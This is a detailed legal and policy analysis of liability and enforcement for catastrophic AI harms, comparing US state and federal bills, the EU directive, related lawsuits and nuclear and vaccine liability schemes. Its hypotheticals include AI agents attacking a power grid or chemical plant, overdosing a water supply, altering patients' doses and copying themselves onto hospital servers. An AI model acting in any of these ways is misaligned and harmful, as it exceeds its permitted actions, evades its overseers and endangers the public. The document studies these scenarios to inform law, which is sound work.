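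The model bill lists what courts should consider when deciding whether an AI model is defective: whether a person could realistically have stopped the model, how good the developer's safety and security protocols were, and how well the developer tested it. Following the state of the art isn't a complete defence. Because these factors concern the developer's conduct as well as the model, courts would still consider much of the same evidence as in a negligence case.

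Victims would get more help obtaining that evidence. The developer must keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years after release. If it fails to produce them, the court may assume the missing records would have hurt the developer's case. A developer that blames someone else's modification must prove that the modification was substantial and caused the harm. It cannot use this defense for changes it should have expected, such as the removal of refusals from a downloadable model.

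### American courts on whether AI is a product

Both bills would settle whether an AI system counts as a product, which courts are now deciding case by case. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had talked at length with its chatbots, died by suicide. The company argued that its app was a service, not a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed the product liability claims to proceed to the extent that they arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included a failure to confirm users' ages. The judge also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

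Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) traces this approach to lawsuits over social media addiction, in which courts looked at particular features instead of classifying a whole platform. The parties in *Garcia* settled without a verdict, and Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026) treats the product question as still open. That is right for the country as a whole, but it understates the *Garcia* order, which found the app to be a product for some of the claims.

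The line between a model's design and the ideas it conveys will be hard to draw in a weapons case. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and a federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product. A developer whose model supplied a poison recipe would compare the recipe to that book. The victims would reply that they are suing over the model's design, which lacked a filter. Victims would have an easier argument if an AI agent had broken into a power grid, because the agent would have carried out the attack itself instead of explaining how to do it.

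OpenAI faces a larger group of cases in California, mostly over suicides and delusions. The Superior Court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) coordinated them on February 3 without deciding whether ChatGPT is a product. The National Law Review counts twelve cases and reports that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". A judge refused in April to dismiss a related federal suit over a murder-suicide, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. That ruling was about a parallel suit in state court and did not address product liability.

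Google has asked a judge to dismiss a suit over the suicide of a man who used its Gemini chatbot, arguing that the family's complaints about design are really about output (MLex, *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide*, 2026). The case closest to critical harm concerns the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three suits, arguing that ChatGPT isn't a product and that the company isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information. A ruling on both points would be useful to anyone suing over a larger attack.

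### Europe's revised directive

The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 expressly defines software as a product, and its recitals treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law. The new directive applies to products that reach the market after that date, while the 1985 directive continues to govern earlier ones.

A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, cybersecurity requirements and the effect of a product's ability to keep learning. The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but does not have to prove negligence or propose an alternative design.

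Victims who present a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

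Another presumption applies to complicated technology. If a defect, or its link to the damage, is still excessively difficult to prove after disclosure, the victim need only show that it is likely, and the court then presumes it. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. If an AI agent in a hospital changed patients' doses and experts could not determine why, an American plaintiff might be unable to go further, while a European one could continue with evidence that a defect was the likely explanation.

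Under the directive, a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. If a hacker and a defect in a developer's model both caused the harm, the developer could not pay the victim less because of the hacker's role. The directive also removes an option, available under the 1985 version, for countries to cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect. The cap could be as low as €70 million, which a critical harm would easily exceed.

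The directive still leaves large gaps. People can claim for death, injury, damaged private property and lost private data, but not for damage to property used only for business. After an attack on a power grid, an injured resident could claim under the directive, but the utility could not use it to recover the cost of its ruined transformers. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, so harm from an entirely new capability might go uncompensated, although countries may restrict that defence.

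In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused a system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Industry groups had argued that the product directive and the EU's AI Act made it unnecessary. The utility with the ruined transformers would benefit from such a directive but must now rely on national law.

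| Text | What the victim must show | Does the developer's care matter? | Help with proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | The model caused harm above a threshold | No | None specific to the act |
| Rhode Island S 358 | The model did something a human would be at fault for | No | Presumption about state of mind |
| AI LEAD Act | Careless design or warnings, a broken warranty or a defective condition | Only for design and warnings | Defect inferred from the kind of accident |
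| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | A defect under state law | Yes, as evidence about defect | Missing records count against the developer |
| EU Directive 2024/2853 | The product was less safe than people may expect | No, but an undiscoverable defect is excused | Disclosure and presumptions |

### Arguments for and against strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in detail for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Negligence cases usually depend on whether the defendant skipped an identifiable precaution. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced models reliably safe, so a developer could take every known precaution and still leave a serious risk. The most important decision may be whether to release the model, and courts seldom treat releasing a product as negligent in itself.

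Suppose a company expects to earn $2 billion from a model. After every reasonable precaution, there is still a 1 percent chance that the model will cause $300 billion of harm, which is an expected loss of $3 billion. Under a negligence rule the company can ignore that loss and release the model. Under strict liability it has a reason to wait until the model is safer. The incentive weakens if the company could never pay $300 billion. (Character.AI, the defendant in *Garcia*, is now bankrupt, according to Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.)

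A second reason for strict liability is fairness to bystanders. What's Up Newp (2025) quotes Weil, who supported Rhode Island's bill, warning that developers "are taking risks that innocent people will be harmed". A company can raise its prices to cover accidents, but a bystander has no contract with it and no say in the release. The Future of Life Institute's point about evidence hidden inside labs is a weaker argument for strict liability, because Europe's disclosure rules address that problem more directly.

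TechNet is mostly wrong to argue that strict liability, which applies regardless of care, removes the incentive to invest in safety. A developer that must pay for every accident saves money whenever it prevents one, so a $10 million safeguard that reduces expected harm by $100 million is worth buying whether or not liability depends on fault. Strict liability also rewards precautions that a jury would not think to ask about. It does remove one benefit of being careful, a defence in court, and losing that defence may affect a company's decisions more than the threat of damages if the company couldn't pay for a disaster anyway.

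TechNet's warning that such liability would be hard to insure is more convincing. A one-in-10,000 yearly chance of a $50 billion disaster has an expected cost of only $5 million a year, but an insurer would need access to $50 billion to honour the policy and would have little accident data for setting the price. But the risk exists whether or not developers are liable for it, and the people near a chemical plant are even less able to insure against a model attacking it. Congress addressed a similar problem with nuclear power through the Price-Anderson Act, under which reactor operators buy private insurance, share larger losses through an industry pool and have their total liability capped. A similar scheme for AI would make the exposure manageable, though victims would bear losses above the cap unless Congress stepped in.

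Strict liability might also keep useful models off the market, because a developer pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit. If a model brings society $40 billion of benefits, earns its developer $5 billion and has an expected harm of $8 billion, society gains from its release but a strictly liable developer loses $3 billion. This supports Ramakrishnan's preference for negligence. But if the same model brings society only $6 billion of benefits, releasing it does more harm than good, and a negligence rule may still let the developer profit from it. The better rule depends on how much of a model's value its developer collects, and governments could subsidise models that mostly benefit other people.

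Open models are the hardest case, since their developers collect very little of that value. TechNet objects that Rhode Island's H 8052 would make a developer pay for harm from strangers' modifications. The bill's definition of a developer also covers a student who fine-tunes a small model. A computing threshold like the one in S 358 would protect the student but not a company that releases frontier weights. The EU exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, which protects volunteers but leaves companies liable for software they supply commercially. An American bill could copy that exemption, but it could then also cover a frontier model released by a charity, which would be just as useful to an attacker as one released by a company.

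## Bills that shield developers from liability for critical harm

Illinois's SB 3444 would shield a developer from liability even if it had been careless, provided the harm was large enough and the developer had published two documents. This is the opposite of strict liability, under which a developer would have to pay even if it had been careful. Other proposals would protect developers whose models are privately certified, or the assessors who check developers' work. Older federal laws on nuclear power and emergency vaccines also limit liability, but they provide a way to compensate victims.

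### How a developer would earn SB 3444's protection

Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. Because that wording is not limited to negligence, it would also block strict liability and product liability claims. The bill doesn't settle who has the burden of proof. Courts often make a defendant prove that it qualifies for an exemption, but they usually make the plaintiff prove the defendant's state of mind, so each side could argue that the other must prove whether the developer was reckless.

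Only developers get this protection. Suppose a water utility lets an AI agent run its treatment plant unsupervised, and the agent recklessly overdoses the water with chlorine, leaving 150 people seriously ill. The residents could sue the utility for negligence but not the developer, even if the developer's mistakes contributed more to the accident. The utility probably couldn't recover a share of the damages from the developer either, because the developer would owe the residents nothing.

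To qualify, the developer must first publish a safety and security protocol. The protocol must summarise seven subjects: testing, risk thresholds, mitigations, the use of outside evaluators, cybersecurity, monitoring after release, and how the developer decides that a model needs further assessment. The bill sets no standard for any of them. For each risk threshold, the developer need only give an "illustrative summary" of what it "may" do when a model reaches it. A protocol could therefore list extra review as one possible response to a model that can design pathogens, and the developer could release the model without that review and still comply with its protocol.

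The developer must also have followed the protocol, but only "prior to the release" of the model, and most misuse can only happen after release. Suppose the protocol promises to monitor customers' requests for signs of weapons work, and the developer shuts down the monitoring team a month after launch to save money. The developer would still meet the condition, and victims would have to show that closing the team was reckless.

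The second document is a transparency report, which the developer publishes when it releases the model. The report identifies the model, summarises the test results and describes the steps taken to address any risks. The developer can redact both documents to protect security, trade secrets and "proprietary information", which could cover most of what an outside expert would want to see.

### Ways to qualify without publishing

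A developer needs neither document if it "does not reasonably foresee any material difference" in capabilities or risk of critical harm between the new model and one it has already evaluated in a similar way. This exception makes sense for minor updates, since a developer that fixes a model's Polish grammar shouldn't have to repeat its tests for biological weapons.

Developers often discover a new capability by testing for it, so a company that adds a large set of chemistry papers to a model's training might honestly expect little change and skip the tests. The word "reasonably" would let a court find that the company should have expected more. The exception at least requires a comparison with a model the developer has evaluated, so a company can't release ten untested updates in a row and compare each one only with the last.

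The bill also has two alternative routes for a developer that has "produced" a similar protocol, whether or not it has published it:

1. The developer commits itself to the EU's safety and security rules for AI models, made under Article 56 of the AI Act. That article provides for codes of practice, and the EU finalised its code for general-purpose models on July 10, 2025, according to PPC Land (2026).
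2. The developer signs an agreement with a federal agency that gives the agency access to its frontier models, helps it evaluate them, and lets the government release information about evaluations of publicly released models.

Under either route, protection doesn't depend on the results. A developer that agreed to the European requirements and then broke them would still qualify, because it had "agreed to be bound". Under the federal route, an agency could find that a model gave dangerous help with weapons, and the developer could release it anyway without losing protection. Some companies would have had little extra to do because they were already signing testing agreements. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* mentions that Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft agreed to tests before deployment, although the announcement of those agreements later disappeared from the agency's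 website.

A developer that takes one of these routes is "deemed to have complied with subsection (a)", which contains the rule against intentional and reckless harm as well as the publishing requirements. Read literally, this wording would protect a developer with a federal agreement even if it had caused the harm on purpose. A court would almost certainly reject that reading, and the bill's synopsis supports a narrower one, but the drafters could have prevented the argument by referring only to the two documents.

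Developers could also comply with the Illinois bill by following another state's "substantially similar" framework. A developer that followed California's SB 53 could therefore claim protection in Illinois that California doesn't give.

Finally, the whole act would lapse if the federal government adopted "overlapping requirements" for frontier developers. Those requirements would not have to be as strict as the act's or cover liability. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, its disclosure duties would probably be enough to end the shield. The shield bill has no rule for disasters that happened before the lapse but had not yet reached court. Illinois's SB 315, by contrast, lets developers comply through a federal standard instead, but only if that standard requires audits at least as rigorous as its own, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

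### The hundredth victim

SB 3444 protects a careless developer only if the harm reaches 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. Suppose a developer carelessly releases a model with a faulty filter, a customer uses the model to make a nerve agent, and each person hurt has $3 million of damages. If the attack seriously injures 99 people, they can sue for negligence, and the developer may owe $297 million. If it seriously injures 100, the developer owes them nothing.

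If *n* is the number of victims and *d* is the average damages, the liability *L* of a careless developer that has met the bill's conditions is:

- *L* = *d* × *n*, when *n* is below 100;
- *L* = 0, when *n* is 100 or more.

(This assumes less than $1 billion of property damage. Above that figure the developer is protected even if only one person is hurt.)

This means a precaution can increase what a developer owes. Suppose a shutdown system would limit an agent's attack on a chemical plant to 80 victims instead of 400, and leaving it out is careless but not reckless. A developer without the system owes nothing, while a developer with it could owe $240 million for other careless mistakes that led to the attack. Companies have other reasons to avoid the larger disaster, including their reputations, but liability law is supposed to add to those reasons.

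The parties would also reverse their usual arguments, with the developer's lawyers trying to show that more people were seriously injured and the victims' lawyers trying to show that fewer were. If one of 99 victims won in court and a hundredth person developed lung disease from the attack two years later, the developer might ask the court to reopen the case.

There is a reasonable argument for capping liability, since an insurer might cover a $300 million loss but not a $30 billion one, and a company can't plan for a claim many times its own value. SB 3444 goes further than a cap, because the victims of a disaster that exceeded a $300 million cap would still share $300 million, while under the bill they would get nothing.

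### Who would judge the protocol

No official would review a protocol before the developer relied on it. Developers taking the federal route would have to file a certification with the attorney general. A false statement in the certification would violate the act, but the bill sets no penalty for one. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, points out that the bill also has no means of enforcing the safety plan.

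A protocol would therefore probably first be evaluated by a judge, in a lawsuit after a disaster. The judge would have to decide only whether the protocol covered the seven subjects and whether the developer had followed it before release. A protocol that accurately described a useless test would qualify. Victims' best chance of getting past the shield would be to argue that relying on such a test was reckless. They might get internal documents to prove it, because whether a developer followed its protocol is a question of fact that a court can't easily settle at the start of a case.

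*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes SB 315's annual audits. These audits at least provide an outside check before anyone is hurt, and a developer that ignored its own framework would be more likely to get caught.

### Support and opposition

OpenAI testified for SB 3444. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes a WIRED report that describes this as a change of strategy, since the company had mostly opposed bills that would make AI labs liable for harm. According to PPC Land, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's Global Affairs team argued that inconsistent state rules would create friction without much improving safety, and that state laws could help if they moved towards a federal system. An OpenAI spokesperson said such approaches reduced the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses.

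Those reasons support uniform safety rules but don't justify excusing a careless developer from paying its victims. In May 2026 OpenAI changed its position. Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor", according to Transformer. She wrote that OpenAI had supported the bill because it contributed to common national standards, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence about the shield for an endorsement.

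That explanation is hard to accept, because without the shield, almost nothing would remain of SB 3444 except the ban on false certifications. Developers would have to publish the protocol and the report only if they wanted the bill's protection. The sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, had also described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI". Still, OpenAI then made a substantive change by endorsing SB 315, including its third-party audits. Transformer believes this was the first time the company had backed such audits in a state bill.

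Anthropic opposed SB 3444 from the start of the public debate. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its state and local government relations, told Munis that transparency legislation should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". This slightly overstates the bill's protection, because reckless developers would still be liable, as would careless ones for smaller harms. Gizmodo cites a report that Anthropic was working privately to change or kill the bill. The company instead supported SB 3261, which became SB 315. According to Munis in April, SB 3261 would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress.

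The press coverage concentrated on these two companies, although PPC Land expects that the bill would also have applied to Google, xAI and Meta.

Legal scholars mostly criticised the bill for requiring too little of developers in return for the protection it gives them. Gabriel Weil, who favours strict liability, told Munis that developers would get "near total protection" from liability for extreme events in exchange for a very weak requirement. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, objected that the bill sets a very low bar for developers, and said that fault usually doesn't matter when a company engages in highly dangerous activities. It is unsettled whether AI development is one of those activities, but her objection doesn't depend on that, because recklessness is harder to prove than ordinary negligence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the bill a contender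 for "worst state AI bill of all time", according to Transformer.

Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that backed SB 315, cited the group's own poll, in which 90 percent of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The question as Wisor describes it leaves out the bill's conditions and its exception for recklessness, so the poll is good evidence that a general exemption would be unpopular but weaker evidence about this bill.

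Cunningham had conceded by mid-April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief, PPC Land reports. The Senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times, and the bill went back to the Assignments Committee on May 22 without a vote, according to the Illinois General Assembly's bill history. The governor signed SB 315 six weeks later, so Illinois now requires safety disclosures without giving developers a liability shield in return.

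### Certificates and licensed assessors

California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let developers voluntarily submit their models for certification by private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" designated by the attorney general. A certificate in force at the time of an injury would have helped the developer defend itself against claims for personal injury and property damage. The bill did not become law.

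SB 813 had two advantages over SB 3444. Someone outside the company would have examined the model before anyone was hurt, and its protection didn't depend on the number of victims. But if developers choose and pay their certifiers, a strict certifier may lose customers to a lenient one. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave top ratings to mortgage securities whose issuers were paying them.

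The legal effect of a certificate matters as much as the quality of the review. If a certificate is a complete defence, a victim who finds an email proving that the developer ignored a known flaw may still lose. If it only creates a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, the victim can use the email to rebut that presumption. A presumption still rewards developers for submitting to a review, and it leaves victims a remedy when the certifier missed something. Legislators remain interested in private verifiers, and Connecticut's General Assembly passed a bill in 2026 for a voluntary pilot programme, according to Transformer.

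The FRONTIER Act, in the text that Representative Lori Trahan's office published, would make licensed assessors immune from suit under federal and state law for losses from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk" of a model they assessed. An assessor only needs to have held a licence at the time, regardless of the quality of its assessment. The separate auditors who check whether companies follow their frameworks would not have this immunity unless they are also licensed assessors.

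The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, so a utility that lost $2 billion of equipment would have no claim. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the PREP Act, a 2005 federal law on medical products for emergencies. A defendant must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of a risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit. This is harder to prove than recklessness. The victim must also meet a higher standard of proof, "clear and convincing evidence", and can't demand documents until the assessor has had a chance to seek dismissal.

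There is a good case for giving assessors some protection from liability. An assessor might earn a few million dollars for reviewing a model that could cause billions of dollars of harm, and few firms would accept that risk. Without assessors, the FRONTIER Act's review of developers' precautions couldn't work. But the developer hires the assessor, and an assessor with almost no liability has less reason to give its client bad news. The government could revoke an assessor's licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, and that is a serious threat to a firm with no other business. Congress could strengthen the deterrent by capping an assessor's liability at, say, ten times its fee instead of removing it.

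The immunity also applies only to catastrophic risks, which the bill limits to foreseeable ones. To claim immunity after a disaster that nobody foresaw, an assessor might therefore have to argue that the danger it missed was foreseeable. And because of the bill's 50-person threshold, an assessor could be liable for an accident that killed 40 people but immune if it had killed 60. The threshold in SB 3444 creates the same problem.

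Unlike the protection in SB 3444, this immunity does not limit the developer's own liability. Victims who could not sue the assessor could still sue the company that trained the model where other law allowed it.

### What nuclear and vaccine laws give victims

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private companies were reluctant to build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. The act caps liability and ensures that money is available to pay claims. Each large reactor site carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of every large reactor contribute to a shared pool, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Above that, Congress has promised to consider further compensation. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurance pools paid about $71 million for claims and litigation costs, according to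 PPC Land.

Victims of the worst nuclear accidents also have less to prove. If federal regulators declare an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", operators give up several defences, including that they were not negligent. Regulators decided that Three Mile Island did not qualify. A larger disaster therefore makes a nuclear victim's case easier, whereas under SB 3444 it would make an AI victim's case much harder. In a $40 billion nuclear accident, the industry would pay about 40 cents for each dollar of loss before Congress did anything, while a merely careless AI developer would pay nothing for a critical harm of the same size under SB 3444.

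The PREP Act is a closer match for SB 3444, because it removes liability instead of capping it. When the health secretary declares an emergency, the companies and people who make, distribute or administer the vaccines, drugs and devices covered by the declaration become immune from nearly all claims over them. The immunity has an exception for wilful misconduct, which the FRONTIER Act copies. In exchange, people with serious injuries can apply to a federal fund for medical costs, some lost income and death benefits, without proving fault.

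That fund has served victims poorly. Applicants usually have only a year from receiving the product to apply. The fund pays nothing for pain and suffering, and applicants can't appeal its decisions to a court. It has turned down the great majority of the COVID-19 claims it has decided. Even so, it gives an injured person somewhere to apply for compensation, which SB 3444 doesn't. The FRONTIER Act's immunity section copies much of the PREP Act's protection for defendants without creating a fund.

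| Law or bill | Who is protected | When the protection fails | What victims get in exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 | Frontier developers | Intentional or reckless harm, or unmet publishing conditions | Published documents, but no money |
| SB 813 | Developers of certified models | No certificate when the injury happens | An outside review before the injury |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed assessors | Wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury | An outside review; claims against the developer are unaffected |
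| Price-Anderson Act | The nuclear industry | Never above the cap | About $16 billion of cover, and easier proof after the worst accidents |
| PREP Act | Those who supply or administer emergency medical products | Wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury | A limited federal fund |

Both federal laws also rest on the claim that the country needs a product that companies might not supply under ordinary liability. That claim is weak for frontier AI. The same week OpenAI disavowed the shield, Transformer reported that Anthropic was set to raise $30 billion at a $900 billion valuation, with no shield in force. Investors may doubt that courts will ever hold AI companies liable for a disaster, but even then, a shield isn't needed to attract their money.

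Weil has a different objection to copying the nuclear model. Scientists broadly agree on how to regulate reactors but not on how to regulate AI, Weil told Politico, according to PPC Land. If the government took over the cost of the worst AI disasters without regulating their causes, developers would have less reason to prevent them, and no one else would require them to.

Bullock suggested requiring AI companies to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to work out how large the risks are. An insurer would want to see a developer's tests before setting a price, and it would lose money if it accepted useless ones. No policy would cover the whole cost of the worst disasters, so victims would still need another source of money.

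## Enforcement by attorneys general and agencies

The attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois enforce their states' frontier AI laws and can sue a developer for violations even if no one has been hurt. The FRONTIER Act would add federal enforcement, including the power to suspend a dangerous model.

### Investigations, penalties and injunctions

An attorney general can demand evidence before suing. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 30, 2026 (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). An injured family generally has to file a lawsuit before it can make a company hand over documents.

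Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, part of SB 53, only the attorney general can bring a civil penalty case against a large developer that breaks its disclosure duties or its own framework.

That section doesn't mention injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something. California Attorney General Rob Bonta could probably get one under the state's older Unfair Competition Law, which treats a breach of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice. New York's attorney general has a similar power against companies that repeatedly break the law.

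SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek more remedies, including an injunction, damages, punitive damages and legal costs. If a developer had tried to avoid liability by putting a risky model in a subsidiary with no assets, a court could also have made the parent company pay.

Agencies have a smaller role than attorneys general. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports but can't fine anyone. The amended RAISE Act creates an oversight office inside New York's Department of Financial Services, which mainly supervises banks and insurers. California's SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models, but the attorney general would have brought the lawsuits.

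### What a violation costs

The last column of this table compares the maximum penalty for one violation with $1 billion of harm. For SB 1047, it assumes that the model's computing power cost $100 million.

| Text | First violation | Later violations | Share of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 10% of the cost of training compute | 30% | 1%, then 3% |
| SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | 0.1% |
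| Original RAISE Act | $10 million | $30 million | 1%, then 3% |
| Amended RAISE Act, SB 315 | $1 million | $3 million | 0.1%, then 0.3% |
| FRONTIER Act, most duties | $1 million a day | $1 million a day | 0.1% a day |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | $10 million a day | $10 million a day | 1% a day |

SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation is $1 million, which a company with $20 billion of annual revenue takes in about every 26 minutes.

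SB 1047 would have capped penalties at a share of what the computing power used to train the model would have cost at average cloud prices: 10 percent for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one. For a $100 million training run, the caps would have been $10 million and $30 million, or 2 and 6 percent of the $500 million in damage that the bill used to define critical harm. For a $1 billion run, they would have been $100 million and $300 million, so penalties could have grown with the industry without an amendment to the law. But training cost is a poor measure of danger, because a cheap model with no filter on weapons requests can be riskier than an expensive one with a good filter.

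California and New York both cut their penalties by 90% before finalising their laws. California's SB 53 once had a maximum penalty of $10 million, according to the California State Assembly committee that analysed the bill. New York's bill still had the higher fines when Governor Newsom signed SB 53, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). New York then reduced them to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and Illinois chose the same amounts.

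Comparing these penalties with the cost of a disaster is slightly unfair, because most violations cause no harm, and a $1 billion fine for a late report would be absurd. It's more useful to compare the penalty with what the developer saves by breaking the rule. Let *S* be the saving, *p* the chance that the state finds out and wins, *k* the number of violations the court counts, and *F* the penalty for each. The expected penalty exceeds the saving only if

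*p* × *k* × *F* > *S*.

Suppose a developer saves $5 million by skipping a promised test, and the state has a 50 percent chance of catching it. At $1 million per violation, the expected penalty would exceed the savings only if the court counted more than ten violations. The developer may still run the test to protect its reputation or avoid a negligence suit, but the penalty gives it little extra reason to do so.

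### One violation or two hundred

SB 53 has no rule for counting violations. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to monitor agents used inside the company, then turns off the monitoring of three models for 200 days. The state could count this as one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million. It could also count one violation per model, for $3 million, or one per day, for $200 million. The developer would argue that legislatures usually write daily penalties into a statute when they want them.

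The FRONTIER Act treats each day that a violation continues as a separate violation. This rule applies to all the bill's transparency and reporting duties as well as to audits. At $1 million a day, a developer that reported an incident 30 days late could owe $30 million, and one that went a year without a framework could owe $365 million. The total would reach $1 billion after 1,000 days.

Violations are harder to count when they involve false statements. A false test result in a published report could be one violation on the day of publication, or a new violation every day until the developer corrects it.

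Two other parts of the FRONTIER Act's penalty rules need redrafting. A large developer that fails to register with the Commerce Department would owe $10,000 a day, but the registration duty is in the same section as the duties that carry $1 million a day. A court would probably apply the lower, more specific figure. For very large developers, the list of punishable violations includes the subsection that lets states opt in to receiving reports, which no developer can violate. It omits the next subsection, which requires developers to keep their assessment records for five years. The drafters probably cited the wrong letter. As written, a developer could destroy those records without owing the $1 million penalty.

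### Acting before anyone is hurt

Until it was amended in August 2024, SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek penalties for any violation. The amended bill allowed them only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Suppose a journalist discovered that a developer had released a model the day before without the required safeguards. The state could have sought a penalty immediately under the earlier version. With no harm yet, the amended bill would have required it to prove an imminent threat, and the developer could have argued that nobody was known to be building a weapon.

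The state could still have asked for an injunction, which matters more than the money if it keeps a dangerous model off the market. But a developer had up to 30 days after first releasing a model to send the attorney general a statement of compliance, so unless an employee came forward, officials might not have learned about weak safeguards until the public was already using the model.

Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a penalty as soon as a developer misses a deadline or breaks a commitment in its own safety plan, even if nobody is in danger. However, a developer with a weak plan may not have broken any commitment.

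States can also use public nuisance law, which covers unreasonable interference with rights the whole community shares, such as safe roads or clean water. A court can order a defendant to remove the nuisance before it hurts anyone. But a state suing over a future cyberattack has to show the risk is already an unreasonable interference, and courts disagree about how far the doctrine reaches. A California appeals court largely upheld a nuisance judgment against lead paint companies in 2017, while Oklahoma's supreme court rejected a similar theory against an opioid manufacturer in 2021.

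### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, in the text that Representative Lori Trahan's office published, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could cover training and use inside the company as well as public release. The process would work as follows:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination, then gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent, the secretary can skip the notice but must explain why in writing.
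2. The secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect immediately and lasts no more than 45 days.
3. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The secretary must hold it and rule within 30 days of the request, and must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
4. If the danger continues, the secretary can issue a final order with written findings. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding.
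5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

If officials learned that an agent had been copying itself onto hospital servers, they could order the developer to stop running the model that same day, whereas a state attorney general would have to persuade a judge first. This process is faster, but it gives the developer weak protection. Apart from constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one. If a model earned $20 million a day, a mistaken order could cost its developer $900 million in 45 days, and if the order then lapsed, the developer might never get a judge to rule on whether it was lawful. The secretary would also judge their own order at the hearing, although a designated officer could conduct it.

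The power may be broader than its name suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the disaster itself doesn't have to be close. A model that might help with an attack in three years arguably poses a present risk. A developer would reply that this reading makes "imminent" meaningless. Congress could settle the point by requiring that the harm itself be likely to happen soon.

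An order would also do little about a model that people have already downloaded. It binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them, but not an unrelated person running a copy at home.

Defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, or $450 million over a 45-day provisional order and $900 million over a 90-day final order. A developer earning $50 million a day from the model would still earn more than it paid in penalties. However, the court would have to order compliance once the government showed a violation, and anyone who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

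Under the bill, no other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this process. A developer could go to court to block any attempt to bypass it.

### Federal and state attorneys general

The US attorney general and state attorneys general could both sue for the FRONTIER Act's ordinary penalties and for injunctions. A state attorney general would first have to opt in to receiving the reports that developers and assessors send to the Commerce Department. Because the bill would displace much of state frontier AI law, these suits could become one of the states' main ways to enforce safety rules.

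The US attorney general would have priority over the states. A state would have to send the federal government a copy of its complaint, normally before filing it, and the US attorney general could join the case and appeal. If the US attorney general sued, any case a state had already started against the same company over the same violations would stop, and no state could start a new one while the federal case was pending.

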